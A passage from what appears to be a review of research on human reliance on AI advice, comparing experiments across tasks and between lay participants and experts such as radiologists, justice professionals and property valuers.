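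The third study gave 11 people, mostly graduate students, the same decisions in person and asked them to think aloud. Eight preferred the examples and ten found them easier to understand, results closer to those from the proxy task than to those from the online decisions. The researchers suspect that talking made people analyse the explanations more carefully. Another possibility is that the participants differed from Mechanical Turk workers, which can't be ruled out because nobody in this study did the task in silence. If the researchers are right, think-aloud sessions, a natural choice when few doctors are available, could make doctors look more careful than they are at work.

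### Four ways in which tasks differ

Most pairs of tasks differ in much more than the question. In a survey of experiments on decisions made with AI, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, picked out four characteristics that could affect whether a result generalises:

- Risk is how much is at stake in the decision, including its effects on society.
- Required expertise is how much training the decision takes. Reading a cancer scan takes a lot, and counting jellybeans in a picture takes none.
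- Subjectivity is the extent to which people can reasonably disagree about the answer, as they do about whether a comment is "toxic".
- Emulation or discovery is about where the correct answer comes from. In an emulation task, human judgment sets the standard, as when an AI learns to recognise horses in photographs. In a discovery task, the answer depends on something outside human judgment, such as whether a defendant is later rearrested.

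Doctors do both emulation tasks, such as checking a heart rate against accepted norms, and discovery tasks, such as choosing the best treatment for a patient with cancer. People can be very bad at discovery tasks, doing little better than chance in experiments on spotting fake hotel reviews. Lai and colleagues warn that people may rely on AI more when a task is hard for them, so results from such tasks may not hold where people outperform the AI.

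They also found that most studies were set in high-stakes fields such as medicine and criminal justice but seldom recruited experts. A high-stakes topic can make an experiment look more realistic than it is. For example, when a crowd worker predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, the prediction doesn't affect the defendant, and the worker loses at most a small bonus for getting it wrong.

Researchers often chose a task because a dataset already existed. This is partly why so many studied reoffending and so few studied hiring, even though the public has worried about AI in both. Even experiments on the same task may differ a good deal. Studies of reoffending vary in the outcome participants predict, the base rate and whether participants get feedback.

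### More information and less certainty

Tasks also differ in complexity. *A Missing Piece in the Puzzle* (Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju, 2023) reviewed the complexity of tasks in 127 papers, using a definition that the management researcher Robert Wood proposed in the 1980s. Component complexity is the number of separate pieces of information a task requires, coordinative complexity is the number of steps, and dynamic complexity is how much either changes along the way. Ana's car task is simple on all three, with a few facts per car and nothing that changes while she decides, while caring for a patient in intensive care is complex on all three. Most tasks in the review had low or medium component complexity, and the highly complex ones tended to resemble real problems and need expertise. The review found little sign that researchers had considered complexity when designing their studies.

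Experiments that varied task complexity have had conflicting results. In one by Bansal and colleagues, people inspected objects for defects with an AI's help and did worse when the objects had more features. Tolmeijer and colleagues had people search for a house that met either three or five conditions and found no effect of complexity, apparently because participants learned as they went.

A larger experiment, reported in *Dealing with Uncertainty* (Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju, 2024), varied both complexity and uncertainty. The 258 participants chose the quickest and cheapest route for a trip. Salimzadeh's doctoral thesis, *Living in the Age of AI* (2024), gives the details. Participants had four, eight or twelve facts to consider. Some did what the researchers called a diagnostic task, planning an immediate trip with exact values for everything. Others did a prognostic task, planning a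 trip two weeks ahead with ranges, estimates and probabilities, such as a low chance of rain. The AI was right about two-thirds of the time, and participants decided in two stages, as Ana did.

People relied on the AI more when tasks were complex and uncertain, but their reliance was less appropriate. Their trust in the AI did not change, so a researcher who used only a trust questionnaire would have missed the effect. The thesis also reports that over-reliance did not keep rising with complexity. With eight facts and a future trip, people over-relied on the AI and performed poorly, but with twelve facts and a future trip, their reliance became more appropriate again and their performance improved. Salimzadeh had predicted low appropriate reliance for the most complex and uncertain tasks. Over-reliance is therefore not necessarily worse in a hospital, where cases are more complex than any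 trip.

If the relationship changes direction between eight facts and twelve, researchers can't extrapolate it to the hundreds in a medical record. The change might also be due to the particular trip scenarios, because each of the six versions of the experiment used only four. The two kinds of task also don't correspond neatly to professions. A judge who considers rearrest is predicting the future. A doctor who makes a diagnosis is judging a present fact, but rarely with exact and complete information, so the doctor may be closer to the participants who planned ahead.

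*Evaluating the Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Model Reliance* (2024) describes a Mechanical Turk experiment in which people forecast college admissions. Their reliance on the model depended on both the difficulty of the task and the model's uncertainty.

### Visual puzzles and law-school questions

For interface designers, it matters more whether the best form of support changes with the task than whether the level of reliance does. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared several forms of support on two very different tasks. In one, 100 students worked on visual puzzles, finding the missing panel in a pattern. In the other, 80 students answered logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). All were studying science or engineering and earned 10 Israeli shekels for each correct answer. Each person did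 ten items, which the researchers chose so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four in each task.

Everyone with AI support saw the AI's answer. Some also saw an explanation written by a large language model, and others saw the probability the AI gave to each option. One puzzle group saw a heatmap of the parts of the image that influenced the AI, and one LSAT group saw an explanation written by a human expert. The table leaves out the heatmap group and the puzzle group that saw only the AI's answer. The accuracy figure for puzzles with a written explanation follows from the other two numbers in its row.

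| Task and support | Followed right advice | Corrected wrong advice | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, AI-written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT, answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT, AI-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT, expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

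(Correcting wrong advice means rejecting it and also finding the right answer, which is harder than rejecting it when there are several options.)

On the LSAT questions, AI-written explanations produced significantly higher accuracy than any other support. On the puzzles, people with no AI got only 24.6 percent right and every form of support helped a great deal, but no form was significantly better than another. People shown probabilities scored slightly higher than the other groups. With 20 people in each group, that difference could easily be chance, so the experiments don't establish that the ranking reversed. They show that a large advantage on one task can be undetectable on another. An LSAT experiment alone is therefore not enough to justify choosing an interface for radiologists.

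It is less clear that the task itself made the difference, because the AI systems also differed. ChatGPT-5 supplied the answers, probabilities and explanations for the LSAT questions. For the puzzles, an older language model wrote the explanations, and a neural network trained on such puzzles supplied the probabilities. The puzzle probabilities were often spread over several options, whereas ChatGPT-5 frequently gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, which would make its probabilities nearly useless for spotting mistakes. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the task from the effects of these differences. They suggest that written explanations may suit verbal problems because the reader doesn't have to translate words into shapes.

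Because the AI's accuracy was fixed at 60 percent, the students probably saw wrong answers much more often than ChatGPT-5's users normally would. No LSAT group worked without AI, so we can't tell whether the students' 72.5 percent was complementary performance. It exceeded the AI's 60 percent, but they might have done as well alone.

In the LSAT experiment, people also gave the AI-written explanations the highest average ratings for clarity, understanding and trust, although the difference in trust was not significant. Their ratings matched their performance, unlike those of the people judging meals, so whether ratings predict performance also seems to depend on the task. In contrast, an earlier puzzle study by the same team, with 27 students, found that adding an explanation to the AI's answer made the students more confident but no more accurate. Seeing the answer alone had raised their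 accuracy from 37.0 to 49.8 percent.

### The spread across many experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) covered a much wider range of tasks in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of existing studies) of 370 results from 106 experiments. For each result, they compared the combination of person and AI with whichever of the two did better alone. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). So Ana's and the apartment buyers' failure to reach complementary performance is typical of the field.

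The average is still a poor forecast for any particular task, because the results varied widely between experiments. Two factors accounted for some of this variation. Combinations of people and AI showed performance losses in tasks that involved making decisions and did significantly better in tasks that involved creating content. They also showed gains when people were better than the AI alone and losses when the AI was better.

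The second moderator matters for experts because they are more likely than crowd workers to be better than the AI. Its effect arises partly because a person who is better than the AI and has the final say can match the better of the two by ignoring the advice, whereas someone who is worse than the AI has to recognise when to follow it. The moderators come from comparing experiments that also differ in other ways, so they suggest where to expect gains but don't prove what causes them.

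### Combining judgments made separately

One finding about an alternative to AI advice has held up unusually well across tasks. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed ten datasets to test a procedure they call the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. Otherwise, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides.

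Suppose people are right with probability p and the AI with probability q, and that their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, a person who receives advice adopts it with probability h if it is right and f if it is wrong. For a yes/no decision:

accuracy with advice = pq + p(1 − q)(1 − f) + (1 − p)qh

accuracy with the tree = pq + p(1 − q)p + (1 − p)qp

In both formulas, the first term covers cases where the person and the AI are both right, the second covers cases where only the person is right at first, and the third covers cases where only the AI is right. The formulas differ only in who settles a disagreement.

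Averaged over the ten datasets, people who disagreed with the AI adopted its answer 34 percent of the time when it was right and 20 percent of the time when it was wrong. At these rates, if a person alone is right 70 percent of the time and the AI alone 80 percent, a person advised by the AI is right about 75 percent of the time, which is less than the AI alone. The tree is right about 83 percent of the time. In practice, though, people and AI systems tend to make some of the same mistakes. The second person in the tree sided with the AI in 71 percent of disagreements where it was right, but also in 53 percent of those where it was wrong. These rates lower the tree's accuracy to about 80 percent.

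The tree did better than advice in all ten datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points, although the advantage was negligible for judging whether beer reviews were positive. It did worse on the cases the AI got wrong, but better overall because the AI was right 77 percent of the time. It needs a second person in roughly a quarter to a half of cases. When the AI explained its advice, the tree did worse than advice in three comparisons, all on fake hotel reviews, where a second person's opinion was little more accurate than a coin toss.

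People were reluctant to change their minds in every dataset, which seems to contradict the over-reliance in the nutrition experiments. Much of the difference comes from the measure and the procedure. The 20 percent figure excludes mistakes that people shared with the AI. In six of the datasets, the same people had also judged the same cases without advice, sometimes moments earlier, which may have made them stick to their first answers. For the other four, Berger and colleagues had to infer how often people adopted advice by comparing groups.

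Only four of the ten datasets included clinicians, who made up 150 of the 1,229 participants, or 12 percent. Two of these datasets covered skin lesions, with 109 clinicians in one and 20 dermatologists in the other. The other two covered lesions found during colonoscopies, with 10 experienced endoscopists in one and 11 less experienced ones in the other. Lay participants judged beer, book and hotel reviews, news headlines, possible deepfake videos and the chance that an offender would be rearrested.

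The result had the same direction for clinicians and lay participants, which is better evidence of generality than any single experiment in this section provides. But the result comes from recombining answers people had already given. Nobody worked in such a tree, and a senior doctor who knows a case is disputed may judge it differently. The datasets also can't isolate the effect of expertise on reliance, because the clinicians judged only medical cases and the lay participants judged only non-medical ones.

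## Do experts use AI advice as lay participants do when both get the same cases?

A fair comparison of experts with lay people gives both groups the same cases and the same advice. Few researchers have managed this, and their results point in different directions, partly because expertise can change several things at once:

- Knowledge of the subject should help an expert notice wrong advice, which would lower over-reliance without raising under-reliance.
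- Confidence should make an expert reject more advice of every kind, right or wrong.
- Experience with a particular tool may teach an expert where it fails, or may turn accepting its output into a habit.
- Liability gives an expert something to lose. It could push either way, since following the advice may look safer if something goes wrong, but the expert still has to answer for the decision.

### Predicting violent crime after release from prison

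Catalonia's Justice Department has used a risk assessment instrument called RisCanvi since 2010. Staff use records and interviews to fill in 43 items about each prisoner, usually every six months. A formula converts the answers into scores for several risks, including violent crime after release. A team of professionals then makes the decision.

Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024) built an experiment around this system in *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*. They recruited 541 Catalan residents through Prolific, an online platform for paid research, at £7.50 an hour plus a £1 bonus for accurate predictions. They also recruited 68 "targeted" participants: 25 data scientists (14 of them students), 4 criminology students and 39 justice system professionals.

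For each case, participants saw 23 facts about a former prisoner, such as any history of violence, and estimated the risk of reoffending within two years. Most then saw a statistical model's estimate and could revise their own. The researchers used their own model because it was somewhat more accurate than RisCanvi's formula. To protect privacy, they made up each case by mixing details from several similar prisoners. Everyone practised on three cases with known outcomes and then judged eleven without feedback, three of which involved reoffenders.

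Only 294 of the 541 online participants can be fairly compared with the experts, because only they saw the same cases. The other 247 took part in the first round. The model did unusually badly on the cases chosen for that round, so the researchers replaced two of them for the second and third rounds.

Portela and colleagues measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender gets a higher risk estimate than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The model scored 0.75 on the revised set of cases. Some participants saw and gave risks as percentages, and others used a score that placed the person relative to other prisoners. These are the average AUCs before and after advice:

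| Participants | Number | Percentages | Relative scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, second round | 146 | 0.58 → 0.67 | 0.61 → 0.62 |
| Online, third round | 148 | 0.59 → 0.67 | 0.64 → 0.66 |
| Data science students | 14 | 0.65 → 0.69 | 0.59 → 0.67 |
| Data science professionals | 11 | 0.74 → 0.73 | 0.67 → 0.72 |
| Criminology students | 4 | 0.77 → 0.83 | 0.75 → 0.73 |
| Justice professionals | 25 | 0.64 → 0.77 | 0.64 → 0.67 |
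| Justice professionals, extra group | 14 | 0.55 → 0.70 | 0.56 → 0.59 |

(Each online round also included 17 people who never saw the model. They scored 0.65 in both rounds.)

Advice raised the average in 12 of the 14 comparisons. The targeted participants generally did better than the online ones, and Portela and colleagues conclude that this contradicts the idea that online participants are comparable to professionals.

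The figures for the justice professionals support a narrower conclusion. The main group of 25 clearly outscored the online participants only after advice, and only with percentages, where they reached 0.77 compared with 0.67 online. Before advice, they scored 0.64, about the same as the online participants who worked without the model throughout. They were ahead of the online participants who were about to receive advice, but mostly by 0.05 or less, which is about one of the 24 pairs of cases each participant ranked (three reoffenders, each paired with eight others).

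The extra group of 14 professionals makes even this lead doubtful. They came from the same population and got a clearer question, about prison for a new violent crime instead of arrest for any new crime. They started below every other group and ended with 0.70 and 0.59. The researchers reasonably attribute this to the noise expected in a small sample, but the main group was hardly bigger, with 25 people divided between two scales. The researchers' own calculation called for 88 people per group to reliably detect a medium-sized difference. They also compared many pairs of groups, so some differences would look significant by chance.

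The domain experts, who knew most about prisoners, revised their estimates most often, in 37 percent of cases, compared with about 26 percent for online participants and 13 percent for data scientists. But these rates count every change, large or small, whether the advice was good or bad. The targeted participants also had more to revise, because their first estimates were generally further from the model's than those of the online participants.

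Confidence doesn't explain the pattern. On a scale from 1 to 5, the targeted participants rated their confidence at about 3.5 and the second-round online participants at about 3.9. People with relevant training were less sure of themselves, perhaps because they knew how hard it is to predict reoffending.

The online groups that expected advice also made worse first estimates than the groups that didn't, at least in the second round. One of the differences in that round was marginally significant. Portela and colleagues suggest that people try less hard when they know they will get a second chance. If so, the first answer in a two-step experiment like Ana's may understate how well people can do alone.

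### How the professionals use their own tool

The researchers then held group discussions with 13 of the targeted participants. Three were data scientists, four were criminology students and six worked with the Justice Department, most of them as psychologists.

The data scientists generally accepted the facts of each case as given, but the professionals questioned them. The professionals thought RisCanvi's answer options of "yes", "maybe" and "no" were too crude to describe a real prisoner, and they missed being able to investigate or discuss an answer. They also said that at work they sometimes "compensate" for a high value on one item with a low value on another, so that the final score matches what they consider appropriate. One said that some colleagues answer more punitively and others focus more on rehabilitation.

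This can distort measures of reliance. Suppose a psychologist considers a prisoner medium risk but expects the instrument to rate him as high. She changes "yes" to "maybe" on an item about hostility, and the score comes out as medium. A researcher who compared the score with her opinion would conclude that she had followed the instrument, when she had overruled it. Records of real decisions can hide this kind of override, and a vignette study, in which participants judge short written descriptions, can't reveal it because the researchers have already filled in the facts.

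The discussions also suggest that experience with a tool affects how people respond to advice. Some professionals believed they were seeing the same RisCanvi algorithm they used at work, although the introduction clearly stated that it was different. The researchers think this belief influenced how willing these professionals were to rely on the algorithm. The 37 percent may therefore partly reflect familiarity with RisCanvi. If so, it is weak evidence of how the same people would treat a new system.

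People also interpreted the same advice differently. The domain experts considered a risk above 30 percent high, while some of the data scientists didn't consider even 50 percent high. The professionals also thought about how far treatment could reduce a risk, whereas the experiment asked only for a prediction. The psychologists worried that judges might disregard their reports in favour of the instrument's score, so they have a reason to care about agreeing with it that online participants don't.

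### Physicians who get wrong advice

The Catalan results can't show whether experts are better at catching mistakes, because the researchers didn't report revisions separately for right and wrong advice in each group. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested this more directly with 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. None of the participants were lay people, so the study compares two levels of expertise within one profession.

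Everyone diagnosed the same eight patients from an X-ray, a short clinical description and a piece of advice, and they saw the advice before giving an answer. The researchers gave each physician wrong advice for two randomly chosen patients. All the advice came from human experts, but the researchers told some physicians that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

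The results for the two patients with wrong advice were:

| Diagnosis | Radiologists | Other physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 28% | 42% |
| One right, one wrong | 44% | 41% |
| Both right | 28% | 17% |

These figures imply that when the advice was wrong, radiologists misdiagnosed about 50 percent of patients and the other physicians about 62 percent. Radiologists also rated wrong advice much lower in quality than right advice, while the other physicians' ratings differed less. This supports the idea that knowledge helps people spot mistakes. But radiologists are better at reading X-rays anyway, and nobody in this study worked without advice, so, as with Ana's cars, we can't tell how many of the errors the advice caused.

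Gaube and colleagues call the physicians who got both patients wrong "susceptible", which implies a trait, but two patients are too few to establish one. If every radiologist had the same 50 percent chance of getting each patient wrong, about a quarter would get both wrong by luck alone, which is close to the 28 percent observed.

Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI, but the label had no detectable effect on either group's diagnoses. A hospital that surveyed its radiologists might wrongly conclude that they would resist AI advice. The crowd workers judging fat in meals showed the same mismatch between ratings and behaviour.

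However, knowledge may not always protect people. *Analyzing Barriers and Enablers for the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence Innovations*, a review of research on radiology, describes a study of older software that helps readers find breast cancer. Povyakalo and colleagues reanalysed data from 50 professionals who had read 180 mammograms with and without the software. With it, the 44 weaker readers' detection rate for easier cancers rose by 1.6 percentage points, while the six best readers' rate for difficult cancers fell by 14.5 points.

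The second result comes from only six readers and 15 cancers, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 3.4 to 25.7 points. Still, it is a reason not to assume that the best experts are the safest users. The software had detected most of the easier cancers. If it missed more of the difficult ones, the best readers may have been reassured when it flagged nothing and searched less carefully than they would have alone.

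### Experts who take less advice

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that experts took less advice than lay people. They gave the same four questions to 70 people who worked in national security, mostly for the US government, and to 301 Mechanical Turk workers. Participants estimated a man's weight from a photograph and forecast the probability of three events: that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric vehicles in 2016, that certain governments would impose sanctions over a cyber attack, and that Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by a given date.

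Participants answered, saw advice and could then revise their answers. They all got the same advice, but the researchers told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Mechanical Turk workers gave the advice more weight when told it came from an algorithm. The professionals gave it little weight either way, less than the roughly 30 percent typical in advice experiments. The two groups differed by about 0.6 standard deviations in the weight they gave the advice.

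This made the professionals less accurate. They did about as well as the Mechanical Turk workers when the advice came from people, but worse when it came from an algorithm. The accuracy result depends on only three events, though, and chance played a large part in them. Tesla missed the target by 3,770 cars, and the sanctions came two days before the end of the year. The advice put the probability of sanctions at only 12 percent, so people who ignored it may well have been more accurate on that question.

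Logg and colleagues provide the best evidence here for the confidence explanation, because the professionals discounted advice whatever its source. Only two of the four questions concerned their field, so knowing more than the adviser doesn't fully explain the overall result. But the researchers acknowledge that the groups differed in more than expertise. Of the 70 professionals, 67 were men, compared with about half of the Mechanical Turk workers, and the professionals were on average seven years older.

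*Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues, 2022) found a more mixed result. Lay participants first did four everyday tasks: identifying the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, sarcasm in online posts, and whether a person earned at least $50,000. Then 37 dermatologists decided from a single image whether to biopsy a skin lesion. Everyone used a slider to show their answer and how certain they were, saw advice, and could then move the slider again.

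The researchers explain the behaviour with a two-stage model. A person first decides whether to respond to the advice at all, a stage they call activation, and then decides how much to change their answer. In the lay tasks, whether the advice came from people or an AI affected whether participants responded, but not how much they then changed their answers. They were more likely to respond to whichever source they expected to be better at the task.

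Like lay participants, dermatologists responded less often when they were already confident and more often when the advice was confident. But they responded to AI advice 30 percent of the time, compared with 34 to 55 percent in the lay tasks. More experienced dermatologists responded less often than junior ones. Dermatologists' prior beliefs about whether people or AI would do better had no significant effect.

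The dermatologists might have been more accurate if they had followed the advice more. AI advice raised their accuracy from 68 to 74 percent, but the advice was 83 percent accurate. On all four everyday tasks, lay participants with AI advice came within about three percentage points of the advice's accuracy or slightly exceeded it. This difference between the groups fits the confidence explanation, but it could also come from the task. The dermatologists judged lesions and the lay participants did everyday tasks such as judging paintings, so the study shows that a similar model describes both groups, but not that they behave alike on the same cases. The lay participants also earned bonuses for good answers, while the dermatologists were not paid.

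Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran two experiments with Dutch citizens (605 and 904 participants) and repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants. Neither group followed an algorithm's prediction more than the same prediction from a human expert. In the second experiment, citizens were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a social group, but the civil servants did not show this pattern.

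Training might explain the difference, but the researchers suggest that a recent scandal may have made the civil servants more alert to biased advice. The survey of civil servants took place soon after the scandal over childcare benefits, in which Dutch authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. If the scandal explains the difference, it reflects recent experience of a failure that the civil servants' own profession was responsible for, and it might fade. The citizens also took part before the civil servants did, so the timing could account for the difference too.

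### Thirteen valuers in Vienna

Estimating house prices is a standard task for lay participants, and researchers have now given a similar task to professionals. In *Evaluating human–machine collaboration*, Kmen, Navratil and colleagues (2026) asked 13 property professionals (seven appraisers and six agents) to estimate what 15 flats in Vienna had sold for per square metre. The professionals worked at their own desks, and the AI model had been trained on 21,736 earlier sales.

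Each professional valued five flats under each of three conditions. In the first, they had only the information available to the model, such as the flat's size and statistics about the neighbourhood. In the second, they could use their normal methods, including maps, online research and a list of comparable sales, but not databases that would reveal the sale price. In the third, they could use the same methods and also saw the model's estimate.

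Some flats sold for prices that nobody could easily have predicted, and more of these happened to fall in the third condition. To make the second and third conditions comparable, Kmen and colleagues removed two flats from each. The average errors were:

| Condition | Professionals | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Model's information only, 5 flats | 18.3% | 10.5% |
| Normal methods, 5 flats | 11.7% | 9.1% |
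| Normal methods, 3 flats | 9.1% | 5.5% |
| Normal methods and model's estimate, 3 flats | 9.6% | 5.4% |

The first two rows suggest that professional knowledge is of limited use without the information professionals normally work with. Experts did much worse than the model when they had only its inputs, but nearly matched it when they used their own methods. If researchers had included valuers in the New York apartment experiment and shown them the same eight facts as everyone else, the researchers might have concluded that expertise hardly matters.

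According to the abstract, experts were most accurate when they had the model's help, but the last two rows do not support this. The average error rose slightly with the model's help, from 9.1 to 9.6 percent, because one estimate missed the price by 72 percent. Without that estimate, the average would have fallen to about 8.0 percent. Eight of the 13 professionals did better with the model, and the median professional's error fell from 9.8 to 4.8 percent. Most of them seem to have benefited while a few did much worse, but this sample can't establish whether the model makes experts more accurate, because one answer out of 39 can reverse the result.

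The four professionals who were most accurate with their normal methods all did worse with the model's estimate. This resembles the mammography result, and Kmen and colleagues suggest that very experienced people may trust their intuition when it conflicts with good advice. Chance could also explain the drop. Each professional's score comes from only three flats per condition, so the best scores were probably partly due to luck and unlikely to be repeated. One of the four was a junior with less than five years' experience, so seniority doesn't explain the pattern well.

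The professionals were not good at judging when to depart far from the model's estimate. The researchers had told them it might be off by about 15 percent. They went outside this range ten times, and eight times their own figure was worse than the model's. On the first flat, however, the model was more than 21 percent off, and none of them departed from it that far. On the three flats left for comparison, copying the model would have lowered the professionals' average error, but seven of the 13 had smaller errors than the model.

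The researchers told participants that the estimate came from a human expert, to avoid prejudice for or against machines. The study therefore shows how professionals use a model's numbers, but not how they treat advice they know comes from AI. Northcraft and Neale had already studied the tendency to stay near a given figure in the 1980s, when they showed estate agents and students the list price of a house. Kmen and colleagues cite that work as evidence of how strongly such a figure influences valuations.

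These experiments can't show how liability affects reliance, because no professional had to answer for a mistake. The prisoners were composites, the X-rays came from a database and the flats had already been sold. Experts followed the advice to some extent in every experiment, often when it was wrong. But compared with lay people, they revised their judgments more in Catalonia and gave advice less weight in the American forecasting study. Researchers therefore can't estimate experts' reliance by raising or lowering a level measured online by a standard amount.

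### When the public are the intended users

Many AI systems now give advice directly to the public, and for these systems an experiment with lay participants would be more informative than one with professionals.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom written medical scenarios and asked what condition might be responsible and what to do about it, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a GP. They randomly assigned each person to use one of three large language models or any other source they liked, such as a search engine.

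The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 percent on average. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2 percent. On both measures, they did no better than a comparison group that used other sources.

Participants often left out details that the model needed. In the other experiments in this section, the advice was already on the screen and people only had to decide whether to accept it. In this one, they first had to get good advice from the model, and their lack of medical knowledge could hurt them at that stage too. A doctor would presumably know which symptoms to mention, so testing the same chatbot with doctors could make it look much safer for the public than it is.

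The study used models from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing information. It recruited the right people, but its task differed from real use because participants read about someone else's symptoms on a page that contained the relevant facts. A person who is ill has to work out which of their own sensations to report, and may be frightened or in pain.

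## Does the laboratory predict what doctors do with AI?

Researchers have tested algorithmic advice most in medicine. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of such advice, and 149 were medical. Medical research on AI ranges from experiments with old scans to studies of current patients, so we can partly check whether some laboratory findings hold in the clinic.

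The most realistic studies often measure only outcomes of care, such as how many cancers a screening programme finds, and these reveal little about reliance. If an AI system is very accurate, a doctor who accepts every suggestion will find more cancers, and so may a doctor who checks each suggestion carefully. To measure reliance, researchers need a record of the AI's advice and what the doctor did with it.

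### Wrong suggestions and experienced readers

In controlled experiments, doctors follow wrong advice much as lay participants do. In 2023 Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, reported an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The radiologists gave each mammogram a category from BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting what a mammogram shows and how suspicious it looks. The suggested category was right for all of the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40. The radiologists chose the correct category this often:

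| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to accuracy when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still less than half the time. The 11 radiologists in the inexperienced group had been interpreting mammograms for an average of five months, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging.

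Nobody in this experiment worked without advice, so the radiologists might have made some of the errors anyway. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, also cautions against applying the percentages to practice, because the AI was simulated and 30 percent of its suggestions in the main set were wrong. The ten correct suggestions at the start were meant to make the system look credible. Radiologists in a hospital would instead form their opinion of a system over months, from the mistakes it made.

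A smaller experiment did include readings without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, on 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. On some scans, the AI marked a harmless variation in a blood vessel as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with the false mark on the screen. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19.

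The very experienced readers still suspected something in 11 of 30 readings, but they did so just as often without the AI. So the advice may not have caused these errors, as with most of Ana's over-reliance. Judging by the numbers, there were also only three readers at each level of experience, so one unusually stubborn or suggestible person could have changed the result considerably.

Experience also helped in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging simulation with radiology residents, doctors training in the specialty. Misleading AI output nearly halved early-stage residents' accuracy on malignant cases but barely changed the accuracy of residents who had completed a breast-imaging rotation. Even when the AI was right, though, early-stage residents chose the correct BI-RADS category for only 44 percent of malignant cases,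 so they probably also found the task itself difficult.

These experiments are consistent with the one by Gaube and colleagues, in which radiologists resisted wrong advice on chest X-rays better than other physicians did. However, experience protected readers more in some experiments than in others. Very experienced readers ignored false marks on brain scans, but many were misled when reading mammograms. An experiment on one kind of scan is therefore a poor basis for deciding that senior doctors can safely use AI on another.

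### Biased advice and explanations

In the lay experiments, explanations did little to stop people following wrong advice. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

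They judged two patients without AI and six with it. For three of the six, the predictions came from a standard model, and for the other three they came from a model that the researchers had made systematically biased. About half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the AI's predictions. Their accuracy without AI was 73.0 percent, and it changed as follows:

| AI model | Without explanation | With explanation |
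|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The biased model did much more harm than the standard model did good. Explanations reduced that harm by an estimated 2.3 points, but the reduction was not statistically significant (95 percent confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The explanations may have helped modestly, but they clearly did not eliminate the harm.

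This is one of the better examples of a laboratory finding that carried over from lay people to clinicians. Like the apartment buyers who could see a model's formula, the clinicians had extra information about the model and still followed it when it was wrong. The size of the harm is harder to compare. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 41 points in the nutrition experiment and 11 points here, but the two studies scored answers differently, so we can't conclude that clinicians are four times as resistant.

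Medical training also doesn't necessarily teach people how AI systems fail. *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, the radiology news site AuntMinnie's report on the same study, notes that 66.7 percent of participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased based on patient demographics. A clinician who knows a great deal about pneumonia might still have no reason to suspect that a model overpredicts it in one group of patients.

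### Why accurate predictions did not help radiologists

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, came closer to real working conditions. They recruited 227 professional radiologists, most of them through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. The radiologists worked online, as many of them normally do, on an interface like their usual one. They read chest X-rays of 324 past patients with an AI system's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither.

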